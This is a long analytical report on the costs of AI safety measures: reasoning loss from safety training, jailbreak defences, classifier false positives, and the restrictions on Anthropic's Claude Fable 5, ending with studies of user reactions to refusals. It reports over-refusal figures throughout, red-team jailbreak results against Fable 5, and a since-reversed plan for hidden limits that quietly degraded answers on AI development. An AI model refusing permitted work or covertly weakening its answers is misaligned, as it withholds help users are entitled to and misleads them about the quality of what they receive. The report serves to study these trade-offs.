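| Harmless requests refused, average | 0.3% | 1.8% | 17.7% | 11.3% |

SafeChain lowered reasoning scores by an average of 4.5 points, ThinkSafe by 3.5 and OPSA by 0.4. OPSA also left the fewest harmful answers, so its advantage in reasoning didn't come from weaker safety training. The loss in reasoning for a given amount of safety therefore depends on the training method, and much of the loss that Huang and colleagues measured probably came from using a crude one.

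Model size also seems to matter. In the Qwen3 family, the smallest model lost nearly four points with OPSA, while the two larger ones lost nothing. The apparent gain of 2.5 points on Qwen3-8B is somewhat doubtful, because it comes from the programming tests, while the model's GPQA score fell from 58.8% to 56.6%. SafeChain also raised one of the programming scores by about ten points. Training a model to refuse is unlikely to improve its programming, so the gain may have more to do with how the models laid out their code. All five models are small by current standards, and the results may not carry over to the largest commercial ones.

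The figures for harmful answers mostly measure responses to fixed prompts, and an attacker who keeps trying gets harmful answers more often. Fu and colleagues tried a collection of human-written jailbreaks on the OPSA version of Qwen3-8B. For 62% of the harmful tasks, at least one jailbreak worked, compared with 100% before the safety training and 91% with ThinkSafe.

Surveys of this research disagree about whether the tax is inevitable. The 2025 survey on trustworthiness defines it as something safety training "will inevitably" cause. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues that the evidence justifies measuring safety and usefulness together, but not assuming that one must fall as the other rises. Fu and colleagues' results fit the second view better, at least for reasoning.

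### Defences against jailbreaks

Developers can also defend a finished model by methods such as screening users' prompts or adding text to them. *You Can't Eat Your Cake and Have It Too* (Mai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested seven such defences on seven models, including GPT-4 Turbo (2023) and Llama 3 (2024). It measured usefulness with 570 multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, safety with about 3,000 jailbreak prompts, and over-refusal with 500 prompts that look dangerous but mostly aren't.

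In their most striking result, one defence, PAT, cut Llama 2's accuracy from 31% to 2%. The text that PAT adds to the prompt may have led the model to refuse or to answer in the wrong format, and the researchers marked answers wrong if they weren't in the requested format. Lost knowledge can't explain the drop, because a model guessing among four options would get about 25% right. Accuracy was 3% with another defence, ICD, which puts an example of a refused request in the prompt. In the over-refusal test, the researchers found that Llama 2 often refused ICD's example instead of responding to the user.

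Formatting also explains the largest gain, in which an older Mistral model's accuracy rose from 18% to 50%. After a defence called SafeUnlearn retrained it, the model began to follow the requested format. These changes matter to anyone whose software depends on the format, but they are not changes in what the model knows.

A defence called SR, which adds a reminder to behave safely, lowered the success rate of jailbreaks by an average of 16%. Average accuracy across the seven models stayed at 51%, so the accuracy test alone would show no loss of performance. But the share of alarming-looking prompts that the models refused rose from 15% to 40%. GPT-4 did better than most. Its accuracy rose from 77% to 82%, perhaps because defences of this kind made it reason at greater length, and its refusal rate rose from 9% to 22%. Llama 3's refusal rate rose from 19% to 76%.

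The worst tradeoff came from CST, a retraining method that Mai and colleagues tested only on Llama 3. It raised refusals to 95% and lowered accuracy by four points. It didn't make the model safer, since jailbreaks had rarely worked on Llama 3 before the retraining and succeeded slightly more often after it.

Mai and colleagues combine the three measures into one score, the cube root of

accuracy × (1 − jailbreak success) × (1 − false refusals).

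The models scored 0.63 without a defence, and the seven defences scored between 0.31 and 0.65. SafeUnlearn scored highest, but the researchers tried it on only two models, so its score is hard to compare with the rest. A filter that looks for gibberish in prompts scored the same as no defence. It refused no harmless prompts, but it also stopped no attacks, because today's jailbreaks are readable text. On this evidence, most of these defences were not worth their drawbacks for users, and the main drawback was over-refusal.

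### Over-refusal

Measuring over-refusal requires prompts that are harmless but look alarming. Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 by hand for XSTest, one of the first such collections, and added 200 unsafe prompts for contrast, without which a model that answered everything would get a perfect score. For the far larger OR-Bench, published in 2024, Cui and colleagues had language models rewrite harmful requests into harmless ones that still sounded dangerous, then used other models to discard any that were still unsafe. Mai and colleagues used a third collection, PHTest, which includes questions such as "how to kill a mosquito".

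It isn't always clear which prompts are harmless. PHTest labels some of its prompts "controversial", and Mai and colleagues took half of their 500 prompts from that group. They also counted a response as a refusal if it apologised and then helped. A careful developer might therefore defend some of the refusals they recorded, and others did little more than make the user read an unnecessary sentence.

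Cui and colleagues found that models that rejected more of the truly harmful prompts generally rejected more of the harmless ones too. This suggests that developers of the time mostly differed in how cautious they made their models. If the models had differed mainly in how well they could tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, the safest models would also have been the most helpful.

The last two rows of the table of results from Fu and colleagues show the same trade-off between preventing harmful answers and avoiding false refusals, though a better method can weaken it. Harmful answers were most common with SafeChain, which also caused the fewest false refusals. ThinkSafe prevented far more harm, but its models refused nearly 18% of harmless requests. OPSA did better than ThinkSafe on both measures, but its models still refused 11% of harmless requests, when the original models had refused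 almost none. OPSA nearly eliminated the loss in reasoning performance, so most of the remaining loss in usefulness came from refusals.

The choice of test greatly affects the measured refusal rate. The refusals in that table come from WildBenign, the harmless part of a collection made for research on jailbreaks, where Qwen3-8B's refusal rate rose from 0.5% to 11.3% after OPSA training. On XSTest, the model refused about 1% of harmless prompts both before and after training, so a developer who checked only XSTest would have missed the increase.

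Explaining the purpose of a request can make a model more likely to refuse it. The blog post *Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more* tested four models on a harmless task, which was to turn harmful requests into safe paraphrases of the same length and technical level. Each model was given the same 100 items three times. When the prompt included the words "for AI safety research", Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused more often, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave incomplete or poorer answers without refusing, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the task. This was one person's quick test on models that developers have since replaced, but Campbell and colleagues found a similar effect among students defending networks, where claiming authorisation made refusals more likely. In both cases, the words meant to justify the request may have drawn the model's attention to danger.

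None of these figures describes the newest commercial models. On ambiguous requests, the 20 models that Uppaal and colleagues tested in 2026 erred more often by giving away too much than by withholding too much.

### Filtering the training data

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data appears to reduce performance least of any of these methods, at least in biology, where O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss on unrelated subjects. It probably helps that dangerous biology documents contain specialised terms that a filter can find, and that few people need the information in them for everyday tasks such as writing an email or fixing a spreadsheet.

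In cybersecurity, defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. If a program copies a user's input into memory without checking its length, for example, an attacker can send an input that is too long and overwrite adjacent memory, sometimes taking control of the machine. A programmer has to understand this flaw to prevent it. If a developer removed every explanation of it from a model's training data, the model would be worse at attacking software, but it would also write more programs with the flaw and miss it when checking other people's code.

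Removing only the texts about attacks might not be enough either. A model that understands in detail how programs run may be able to work out how to break them, whereas it is harder to deduce a particular virus's properties from general biology. A filter strict enough to keep a model from working out attacks would have to remove much of the material that makes it good at programming, which is one of the main things customers pay for.

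Developers can also add text instead of removing it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes inserting synthetic text into the training data to make a model better behaved, with only a marginal effect on its general abilities. This leaves hazardous knowledge in place. The paper also counts the difficulty of adopting a method as part of its tax. Adding documents requires no new algorithm, so a developer has less reason to skip it.

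### Classifiers

A classifier doesn't change the model's weights, so the answers it lets through are as good as before. Its drawbacks are that it blocks some requests and needs extra computing. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured both at Anthropic in *Constitutional Classifiers*, before the company deployed the system.

The "constitution" in the title is a written list of topics to block and topics to allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked topics include buying and purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed topics include school chemistry and the properties of household products. The researchers had a language model write examples of both kinds and trained the classifiers on them. Without the examples of harmless topics, the classifiers did much worse at a given rate of false positives.

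The researchers' first prototype covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a commercial product. An improved version with the same scope refused about 1.74%. The researchers then built a version for chemical weapons alone. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%, and it cut the success rate of a set of synthetic jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%.

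The best known of these figures, the 0.38-percentage-point increase in refusals, amounts to about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Anthropic's announcement of the research, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), notes that the increase was not statistically significant. The figure also covers only one kind of weapon.

The classifiers affect people who ask about chemistry much more than the average user. On 1,000 harmless chemistry-related queries from real conversations, Claude refused 3.6%, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the increase across all traffic. The classifiers made more mistakes on expert questions, wrongly flagging 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 26% of those in GPQA, a test of expert knowledge. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of protection, so some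 of the false positives result from small classifiers' limited capability in chemistry and should decline as classifiers improve.

Developers also decide how many false positives to accept. Sharma and colleagues set limits in advance, such as blocking no more than 5% of single-question chats in a public collection, and chose the settings that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. Other developers could raise the limits if they worry more about weapons, or lower them if they worry more about losing chemists as users.

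Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, greatly reduced the computation the system needs by checking in two stages. The first is a probe, a very simple classifier that reads the model's internal calculations as the model writes. The model makes those calculations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second, larger classifier, which reads the question and answer together. Because the probe can't block anything by itself, it can be set to flag exchanges on weak evidence. In December 2025, the researchers ran the system on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, recording its verdicts without enforcing them, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computation at about 1%.

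Anthropic describes the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop in refusals, but the two figures come from different models, traffic and lists of topics. Cunningham and colleagues also report 0.073% for their own implementation of the older design, which makes the improvement closer to a third. Two intermediate versions flagged less than the final one, at under 0.04%. The final system needs only 3.5% of the older one's computing overhead, a much larger gain than in refusals. It was also harder to break, with testers finding one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design.

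Classifiers can also make the model less useful to people who get past them. Cunningham and colleagues examined two jailbreaks that break a request into pieces and disguise the answer. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74% of a set of GPQA questions normally, 49% with one jailbreak, and 32% with the other, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. These jailbreaks are therefore less useful than an unrestricted model as capable as Claude Opus 4 normally is. The researchers expect attackers to find jailbreaks that reduce performance less.

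### Refusal rates and real work

A low refusal rate can still mean frequent interruptions for some people. If a classifier blocks a share *p* of someone's requests, independently of one another, the chance of at least one block in *n* requests is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At the 3.4% that Sharma and colleagues measured for chemistry, a person who asks 20 questions has a 50% chance of being blocked at least once. At the 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues measured across all traffic, the chance is 1%. Real blocks are not independent, since a chemist working on a sensitive class of compounds may be blocked every day while most other users will never be.

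Blocks do more damage in long tasks. An AI agent may take hundreds of steps to test a piece of software, and a block at any of them can stop the job. A benchmark made of separate questions would count that block as one refusal among hundreds of answers. However, people can often rephrase a blocked question and get what they need, which most benchmarks don't allow for. A fallback, like the one on Claude Fable 5, also reduces the disruption.

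Benchmarks also give every prompt the same weight, so a trivial refusal counts as much as a serious one. If a model won't explain how to kill a mosquito, the user loses a few seconds, because any search engine has the answer, but a scientist might lose a day if the model stops halfway through analysing a laboratory's results.

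## Claude Fable 5: one model released at two levels of restriction

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released a new model in two versions, Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of vetted organisations that defend important software. Both versions have the same weights, so if Fable 5 does worse than Mythos 5 on a test, the cause is its restrictions or chance. Most studies of the alignment tax use small open-weight models, whereas Fable 5 was a leading commercial product.

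The comparison is imperfect because few outsiders could test Mythos 5, so most of its scores come from Anthropic. Mythos 5 also still has some restrictions. Anthropic removed only the cybersecurity safeguards for its first partners, and planned to give selected biologists a version with only the biology and chemistry safeguards removed.

Both versions cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Unlike IBM with its printers, Anthropic wasn't using the weaker version to charge different customers different prices.

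### What happens to a blocked request

The classifiers on Fable 5 cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of cutting-edge AI models, and distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing one). According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document released with both versions, the cybersecurity classifiers reuse the two-stage design of the company's Constitutional Classifiers. In training, Anthropic gave extra weight to long tasks that an AI agent carries out by itself, because it considers these the main route to widespread abuse.

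The fallback to Claude Opus 4.8 was automatic in Anthropic's apps, but companies that reached Fable 5 through the programming interface had to set it up themselves. In the apps, the conversation stays on Opus after a block until the user switches back, according to Anthropic's help page. The classifiers may then block Fable 5 again, because the flagged request is still part of the conversation. Users can turn off automatic switching, so that a block pauses the conversation and they can reword the message. A count of blocked requests leaves out the later answers that a user got from the weaker model after a single false positive.

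### The safety margin

The classifiers treat the four categories of cybersecurity request differently. The table summarises what Anthropic intended for Fable 5 after its return in July.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of water or power systems, smuggling out stolen data | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known users |
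| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, though some false positives remain |

Even the prohibited category includes some ordinary defensive work. For example, Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly practise evading antivirus software, but it blocks help with this because the potential for harm is high and real attackers do it often.

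Fable 5 blocks a large fraction of low-risk requests, and these make up much of its safety margin. Classifiers make mistakes, so a threshold set exactly where harmful requests begin would let some of them through. Anthropic instead set the threshold to block many harmless requests too, and says the margin was much larger than at any of its previous launches. The margin also limits what people can gain from a weak jailbreak. Someone who slightly tricks the classifier may get help with a low-risk request that is normally blocked, such as finding a simple flaw, without getting anything dangerous.

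False positives would outnumber correct blocks even without a wide margin, because harmful requests are rare. The following figures are invented. Suppose users send 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and a filter catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It stops 99 harmful requests and blocks about 5,000 harmless ones. In general, if *h* is the share of requests that are harmful, *d* the share of those that the filter catches, and *f* the share of harmless requests it flags,

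share of blocks that are correct = *hd* / [*hd* + (1 − *h*)*f*].

Here about 2% of blocks are correct, so a blocked user is almost certainly harmless, even though the filter classifies more than 99% of all requests correctly. Reducing *f* to 0.05% would cut false alarms to 500 and make about one block in six correct.

Suppose the developer then widens the margin until the filter catches all 100 harmful requests, and this raises *f* to 2%. The filter now blocks about 20,000 harmless requests, 15,000 more than before, to stop one additional harmful request. If each false alarm costs a user 50 cents' worth of time, stopping that request costs $7,500. That is a small price if the request would have led to a ransomware attack on a hospital, but the money is wasted if the sender gets the same answer from another model.

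The example understates the case for a margin in one respect, because attackers try more than once. If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting past the filter, someone who tries 100 independent variations has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Who meets the restrictions

At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes both correct and mistaken blocks. Two months later, in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked.

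Both statements can be true because most people don't ask about biology. In another invented example, 30 out of 1,000 sessions concern biology or chemistry, and 28 of those fall back to Opus. Of the other 970 sessions, 15 fall back. The fallback rate is 4.3% overall, but 93% for biology and chemistry sessions and about 1.5% for the rest.

Outside tests found higher rates, mainly because they contain more science and programming than everyday use. The outside figures below come from the article *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, which collected results from several evaluators, including the testing firms Artificial Analysis and Vals AI.

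| Use or test | Share diverted or refused | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' sessions at launch | Under 5% | Anthropic |
| Intelligence Index, a set of 10 tests | About 8% of tasks | Artificial Analysis |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | 9% of questions | Artificial Analysis |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, programming tasks | 20.9% of attempts | Anthropic |
| Agents' Last Exam, long tasks for AI agents | About 35% of tasks | The test's evaluators |
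| Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% | Vals AI |
| ExploitBench, writing exploits | 99.3% of attempts | Anthropic |

On ExploitBench the classifiers acted after an average of 27 steps, which can leave an attacker with some partial work.

Anthropic also ran a conventional test of over-refusal, using harmless prompts on sensitive subjects in seven languages. Fable 5 refused 0.01% of them through the API and 0.49% in the Claude.ai app. Model switching was active, so prompts that Opus answered presumably didn't count as refusals. The refusal rates are therefore a poor measure of how restricted Fable 5 was, since it was diverting most questions about biology.

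Anthropic also required customers to let it store their prompts and Fable 5's answers for 30 days, to help it detect attacks. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, refused to expose its private questions in this way, so it didn't run its verified evaluation.

### What the fallback preserves

Vals AI scored Fable 5 twice, once with Opus 4.8 answering the questions Fable 5 refused and once with every refusal marked wrong. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of a graduate-level science test, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with Opus 4.8's answers and 55.56% without them, dropping it from second place to 94th. Its score on Vals AI's overall index, which is made up of economically useful tasks, fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

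The gap on GPQA Diamond equals the share of questions that Fable 5 refused multiplied by Opus's accuracy on those questions. Even if Opus answered all the refused questions correctly, Fable 5 refused at least 38% of the test. Nearly all of these refusals were presumably false positives, since the test consists of academic science questions that have been public for years and whose answers don't help anyone build a weapon.

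The fallback to Opus recovered almost all of the lost score on GPQA Diamond. Anthropic reports 94.1% for Mythos 5, about one point more than Vals AI measured for Fable 5 and Opus together. But Anthropic considers the test too easy to distinguish the newest models, so this result doesn't show how much weaker Opus is on difficult work.

On Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% on the tasks that Fable 5 completed itself and 17.6% on those diverted to Opus, often partway through. The diverted tasks were no harder than the rest for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which passed 23.8% of the tasks that Fable 5 completed itself and 24.0% of the whole set. Opus 4.8 passed 15.8% of the tasks that Fable 5 completed itself, seven points below Fable 5. Users whose tasks switched to Opus therefore probably lost part of Fable 5's advantage, about five to seven points.

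One of the article's figures for this test must measure something different from the others. If 35% of tasks were diverted, pass rates of 22.8% and 17.6% would combine to 21.0%. Fable 5's combined score was 22.0%, which implies that about 15% of tasks were diverted.

This table compares the two versions directly, using only scores from Anthropic's own tests. The scores for Fable 5 include answers from Opus.

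| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 95.5% | 95% | 88.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder repairs) | 80.3% | 80% | 69.2% |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |

The restrictions made almost no difference on ordinary programming and office tasks, except on Terminal-Bench. Mythos 5 scored 5.3 points higher than Opus there, but Fable 5 scored only 1.6 points higher, even though about four in five attempts met no block. If the blocks caused the whole 3.7-point gap between Mythos 5 and Fable 5, they lowered the score on the affected attempts by about 18 points. That could be because Opus does badly when it takes over another model's half-finished work, or because the blocked tasks were the ones where the stronger model helped most. Some of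 the gap may also be chance, since the benchmark has only 89 different tasks.

### What the restriction withholds from attackers

For a fallback to restrict dangerous use without making the system much less useful to legitimate users, the weaker model must be much worse at the dangerous task but nearly as good at theirs. Anthropic's scores for Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 show how far each condition was met. In the cybersecurity tests, both models ran without the classifiers.

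| Task | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a working exploit for known Firefox crashes | 88.4% | 8.8% |
| Finding a new flaw in open-source software and turning it into a serious attack tool | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| Reproducing a known flaw from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |
| Answering research questions about biology patents | 79.8% | 68.8% |
| Answering health professionals' questions | 66.0% | 56.9% |
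| Correcting errors in laboratory procedures | 66.7% | 59.6% |
| Organic chemistry | 90.1% | 86.2% |

In the terms used earlier, the substitute's relative capability *r* is about 0.1 for writing Firefox exploits and 0.93 for reproducing known flaws. Diverting the first kind of request to Opus withholds a great deal from an attacker, while diverting the second withholds little and mainly annoys defenders. (The Firefox test left out some of the browser's defences, so the exploits wouldn't all have worked on a real computer.)

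The biology and medicine scores suggest a moderate loss of 4 to 11 points. The loss may be greater in open-ended research. Anthropic reports that in blind comparisons, its scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus-class models about 80% of the time. The scientists were judging their employer's product, but the blinding makes that less of a concern.

Attackers could use models other than Opus 4.8, but the alternatives in June 2026 weren't much better. On ExploitBench, Mythos 5 completed 78% of the steps towards a full exploit, Opus 4.8 completed 40%, and GPT-5.5 completed 34%. If harm were proportional to these scores, the restriction would prevent about half the harm even if every attacker switched to another model. A stronger rival model with weak safeguards would reduce that share.

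People can also break the safeguards. Anthropic built an automated attacker from a version of Opus 4.7 that doesn't refuse requests, and had it try to make several models complete short hacking tasks. It succeeded on 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7 and 57% with Opus 4.8, but only 5% with Fable 5. In a public contest with cash rewards, participants made about 100,000 attempts against similar safeguards on Opus 4.8. They got past the safeguards on two individual tasks but found no universal jailbreak (one that works on most or all tasks). But participants had no access to the programming interface, which made automated attacks difficult.

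The UK government's AI Security Institute was more successful against Fable 5 itself. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a complete one. The safeguards therefore probably stop casual misusers and slow experts, who might find it quicker to use a different model.

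### The hidden limits

The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes Anthropic's original description of Fable 5's hidden limits on AI development. Anthropic would alter the user's prompt, apply steering vectors (adjustments that push the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction) or attach a small set of extra trained weights. The model would still answer politely but be worse at developing advanced language models. Anthropic later disclosed that early prototypes had caused repeated reasoning failures, which it says it fixed before launch.

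Anthropic expected the affected 0.03% of traffic to be concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on those organisations could have been large. The limits would have affected up to 30% of their requests if they accounted for 0.1% of all traffic, or up to 3% if they were heavy users and accounted for 1%.

Anthropic limited Fable 5 out of concern that rival developers might use it to build equally dangerous models with weaker safeguards. It hid the limit so that it could release the model quickly with very few false positives, according to a statement that the software developer Willison (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. The company argues that a visible safeguard has to be robust, which takes time, because people can probe it to find its edges, while an invisible one can be narrower.

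Hiding a limit also keeps users from switching to other models. A user who gets a refusal can try another model within seconds, but one who gets a plausible, mediocre answer has no particular reason to. For the developer, this may be the most effective kind of restriction, since the people it targets keep using the weakened product.

The same property harms legitimate users. A researcher whose experiment fails can't tell whether the idea was bad or the model gave deliberately poor advice, and might abandon a good idea. Users can't report false positives they don't know about, so Anthropic would also have had trouble checking its claim that there were few. Customers were paying for the model but couldn't rule out being among the 0.03%, so everyone working on AI had some reason to distrust its answers.

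Critics also objected to the purpose of the limits. In reactions collected by Goldman, Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, said that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own AI research while weakening it for others, which would concentrate power without stopping progress. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy supported the claim that companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Behnam Neyshabur, formerly of Anthropic, worried for scientists who develop AI to study diseases such as cancer.

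Anthropic apologised and reversed the policy within two days of the launch. It says it can't target visible safeguards as narrowly as hidden ones, so the change probably caused some additional false positives. The change still seems worthwhile, because a user who sees a false positive can reword the request, complain or use something else.

### The export-control suspension

After the Amazon researchers reported that they had got past Fable 5's safeguards, the export controls of 12 June kept the model from the public for 19 days. The model had identified software flaws and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit one. According to Tom's Hardware, the controls applied even to Anthropic employees who weren't American citizens.

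Anthropic gave the single exploit task to eight other models, including the small, inexpensive Claude Haiku 4.5, and reports that all of them could write the same demonstration. An attacker who lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June could therefore have done this particular job with almost any current model. The suspension also withheld Mythos 5's much stronger abilities, but only vetted defenders had access to that model.

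Anthropic trained a stricter classifier to get the controls lifted. It blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more routine debugging. Anthropic says the technique had only reached into the safety margin and exposed no dangerous ability. If that is right, the change made the model somewhat less useful to programmers and prevented almost no harm, but it satisfied the government, which allowed customers to have the model. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

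Anthropic then proposed a scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from 0 to 4 and combines four scores:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could learn about it

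If a jailbreak adds nothing to what existing tools can do, it gets a 0 overall, regardless of its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have been serious, but today it would score 0 because every scanner detects the flaw.

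This scale measures harm relative to the available substitutes, as the estimate of harm averted requires. The Amazon finding would presumably have scored low on it. Anthropic benefits from low scores, so a government might reasonably want someone else to decide what counts as an existing tool. The proposal partly guards against lenient scoring by allowing reviewers to raise a calculated score but not lower it.

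### Changes since the summer

The largest relaxation came in August, when Anthropic took advice from experts, rewrote the list of subjects its biology classifier permits and blocks, and retrained the classifier. Anthropic reported about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks in its own testing. People asking about symptoms, laboratory results or school biology gained most. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so professionals in those fields may have noticed no improvement.

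A fall of that size means that most of the original fallbacks were avoidable. Anthropic says that refining the classifier first would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. This defence is fairly strong, because a biologist whose request fell back to Opus 4.8 still got the best model that Anthropic would have offered the public during a delay. Biologists gained little from the launch, but compared with a delay they lost little beyond some inconvenience, and other users got the better model sooner.

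On 1 September, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 replaced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as Anthropic's most capable models. The new models also share one set of weights. According to their *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026), Fable 5.1 lets any user look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5 had partly blocked. Relaxing this restriction is sensible, because Opus 4.8 was only slightly worse than Mythos 5 at reproducing known flaws. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because the new model is better at hacking, but it says that Fable 5.1 produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch. The biology safeguards are the same as Fable 5's.

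Verified professionals can get Mythos 5.1 through access programmes. Anthropic also uses the model in Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code for flaws and suggests repairs for a person to review. Any Claude Enterprise customer can buy Claude Security and get some of the benefit of the less restricted model without being able to give it arbitrary instructions. This approach works better for jobs with a predictable result, such as a repaired program, than for open-ended research.

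Anthropic now applies similar restrictions to less powerful models. Claude Opus 5, released in July, diverts suspicious cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, though less often than Fable 5 does, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Anthropic also deliberately left cybersecurity tasks out of Opus 5's training, a limit that wider access can't remove.

By mid-October 2026, Fable 5 and 5.1 were sending blocked biology requests to Opus 5 and blocked hacking requests to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic had also begun charging for some requests that its classifiers block before the model writes anything, to deter people from repeatedly testing the safeguards. The charge applies to biology, distillation and AI development, where the company says its false positives are rarest, but not to cybersecurity. A biologist whose harmless question is blocked can therefore pay both for the block and for the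 answer from Opus. Anthropic still advises against using either Fable model for professional biology research or drug development.

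## How ordinary users respond to refusals and removed features

Most people never ask a chatbot for an exploit or a virology protocol. They are more likely to be refused a crude joke, a violent story, a sexual conversation or a way to cheat at a video game. Surveys and votes show that people dislike refusals, often strongly. They can easily switch to another chatbot, but the evidence that refusals make them leave is weaker and varies from one model to the next.

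### What people say

In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng, Hu and colleagues had 480 Americans rate a total of 3,840 chatbot responses. Each question came with a motive for asking it. For example, someone asking for classic jokes wanted either to fill a light-hearted coffee-table book or to rework the jokes to offend a group of people. Each response was either a full answer or one of four kinds of refusal: a flat refusal, a refusal with a reason, an offer of help with something safer, or a partial answer with general information but nothing the person could act on.

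People rated all four refusals below a full answer. The flat refusal did worst, particularly on satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again. The partial answer did best, lowering favourable ratings by less than half as much as the flat refusal. The assigned motive made almost no difference overall. Participants assigned a malicious motive still preferred a full answer, and they reacted more negatively to a refusal than those assigned a harmless one. If real misusers feel the same way, they have more reason than other people to look for an unrestricted version. But these participants were only acting, and the researchers couldn't check whether they stayed in character.

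The partial answers may have been popular partly because they were deliberately vague and didn't mention that anything was missing. Participants rated each response right after reading it and never had to use it. People who discovered the omission later might be less forgiving, as AI researchers were when they learned of the hidden limits on Fable 5. Zheng and colleagues also found that nine leading models rarely gave partial answers by default. All nine predate OpenAI's switch to safe-completions, which reward similar answers.

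People also dislike refusals that have nothing to do with safety. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 participants 18 responses each to factual questions. Some responses were correct and others false, and most participants also saw either a few or many refusals. Participants liked the correct answers best and the refusals least, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. Explaining a refusal made it more acceptable when refusals were rare but not when they were frequent. Refusing some questions did not make a system's other answers seem more accurate than those of a system that always answered.

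The explanations in that experiment cited missing or conflicting information, so the results suggest that part of the annoyance comes from not getting an answer, whatever the reason. They don't show whether refusals on ethical grounds annoy people more.

### What people choose

Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena type a prompt, read answers from two models and pick the better one or declare a tie. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons, leaving out longer conversations so that each vote concerned a single pair of answers. He labelled 3,500 responses by hand and used them to train a language model to sort the rest into five types. The model classified 88% of the responses in a test set correctly.

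| Type of response | Share of all responses | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Answer with an ethical caveat | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Answer with a caveat about the model's limitations | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Refusal on ethical grounds | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% |
| Refusal for lack of ability or information | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% |

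When the other model gave an ordinary answer, an ethical refusal won the vote 4% of the time and a technical refusal 13%. After Pasch controlled for which models were competing, how long the responses were and how closely they followed the prompt, an ethical refusal still lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points, compared with 21 for a technical refusal. He suggests that people take an ethical refusal as a judgement on their motives, whereas they accept that a chatbot may not know today's gold price. That seems plausible, but voters didn't give their reasons.

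Voters were a little more tolerant of refusals when the prompt was plainly objectionable. Ethical refusals won 11% of the time when OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged the prompt and 7% when it hadn't. They did best on prompts about hate (17%) and illegal activity (15%) and worst on sexual prompts (5%), though the hate and sexual groups each contained only about 40 refusals. The tool had flagged 30% of the prompts that drew an ethical refusal. Many of the others were harmless or ambiguous requests, like those in over-refusal benchmarks. Longer ethical refusals also won more often, and an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a win rate nine percentage points higher.

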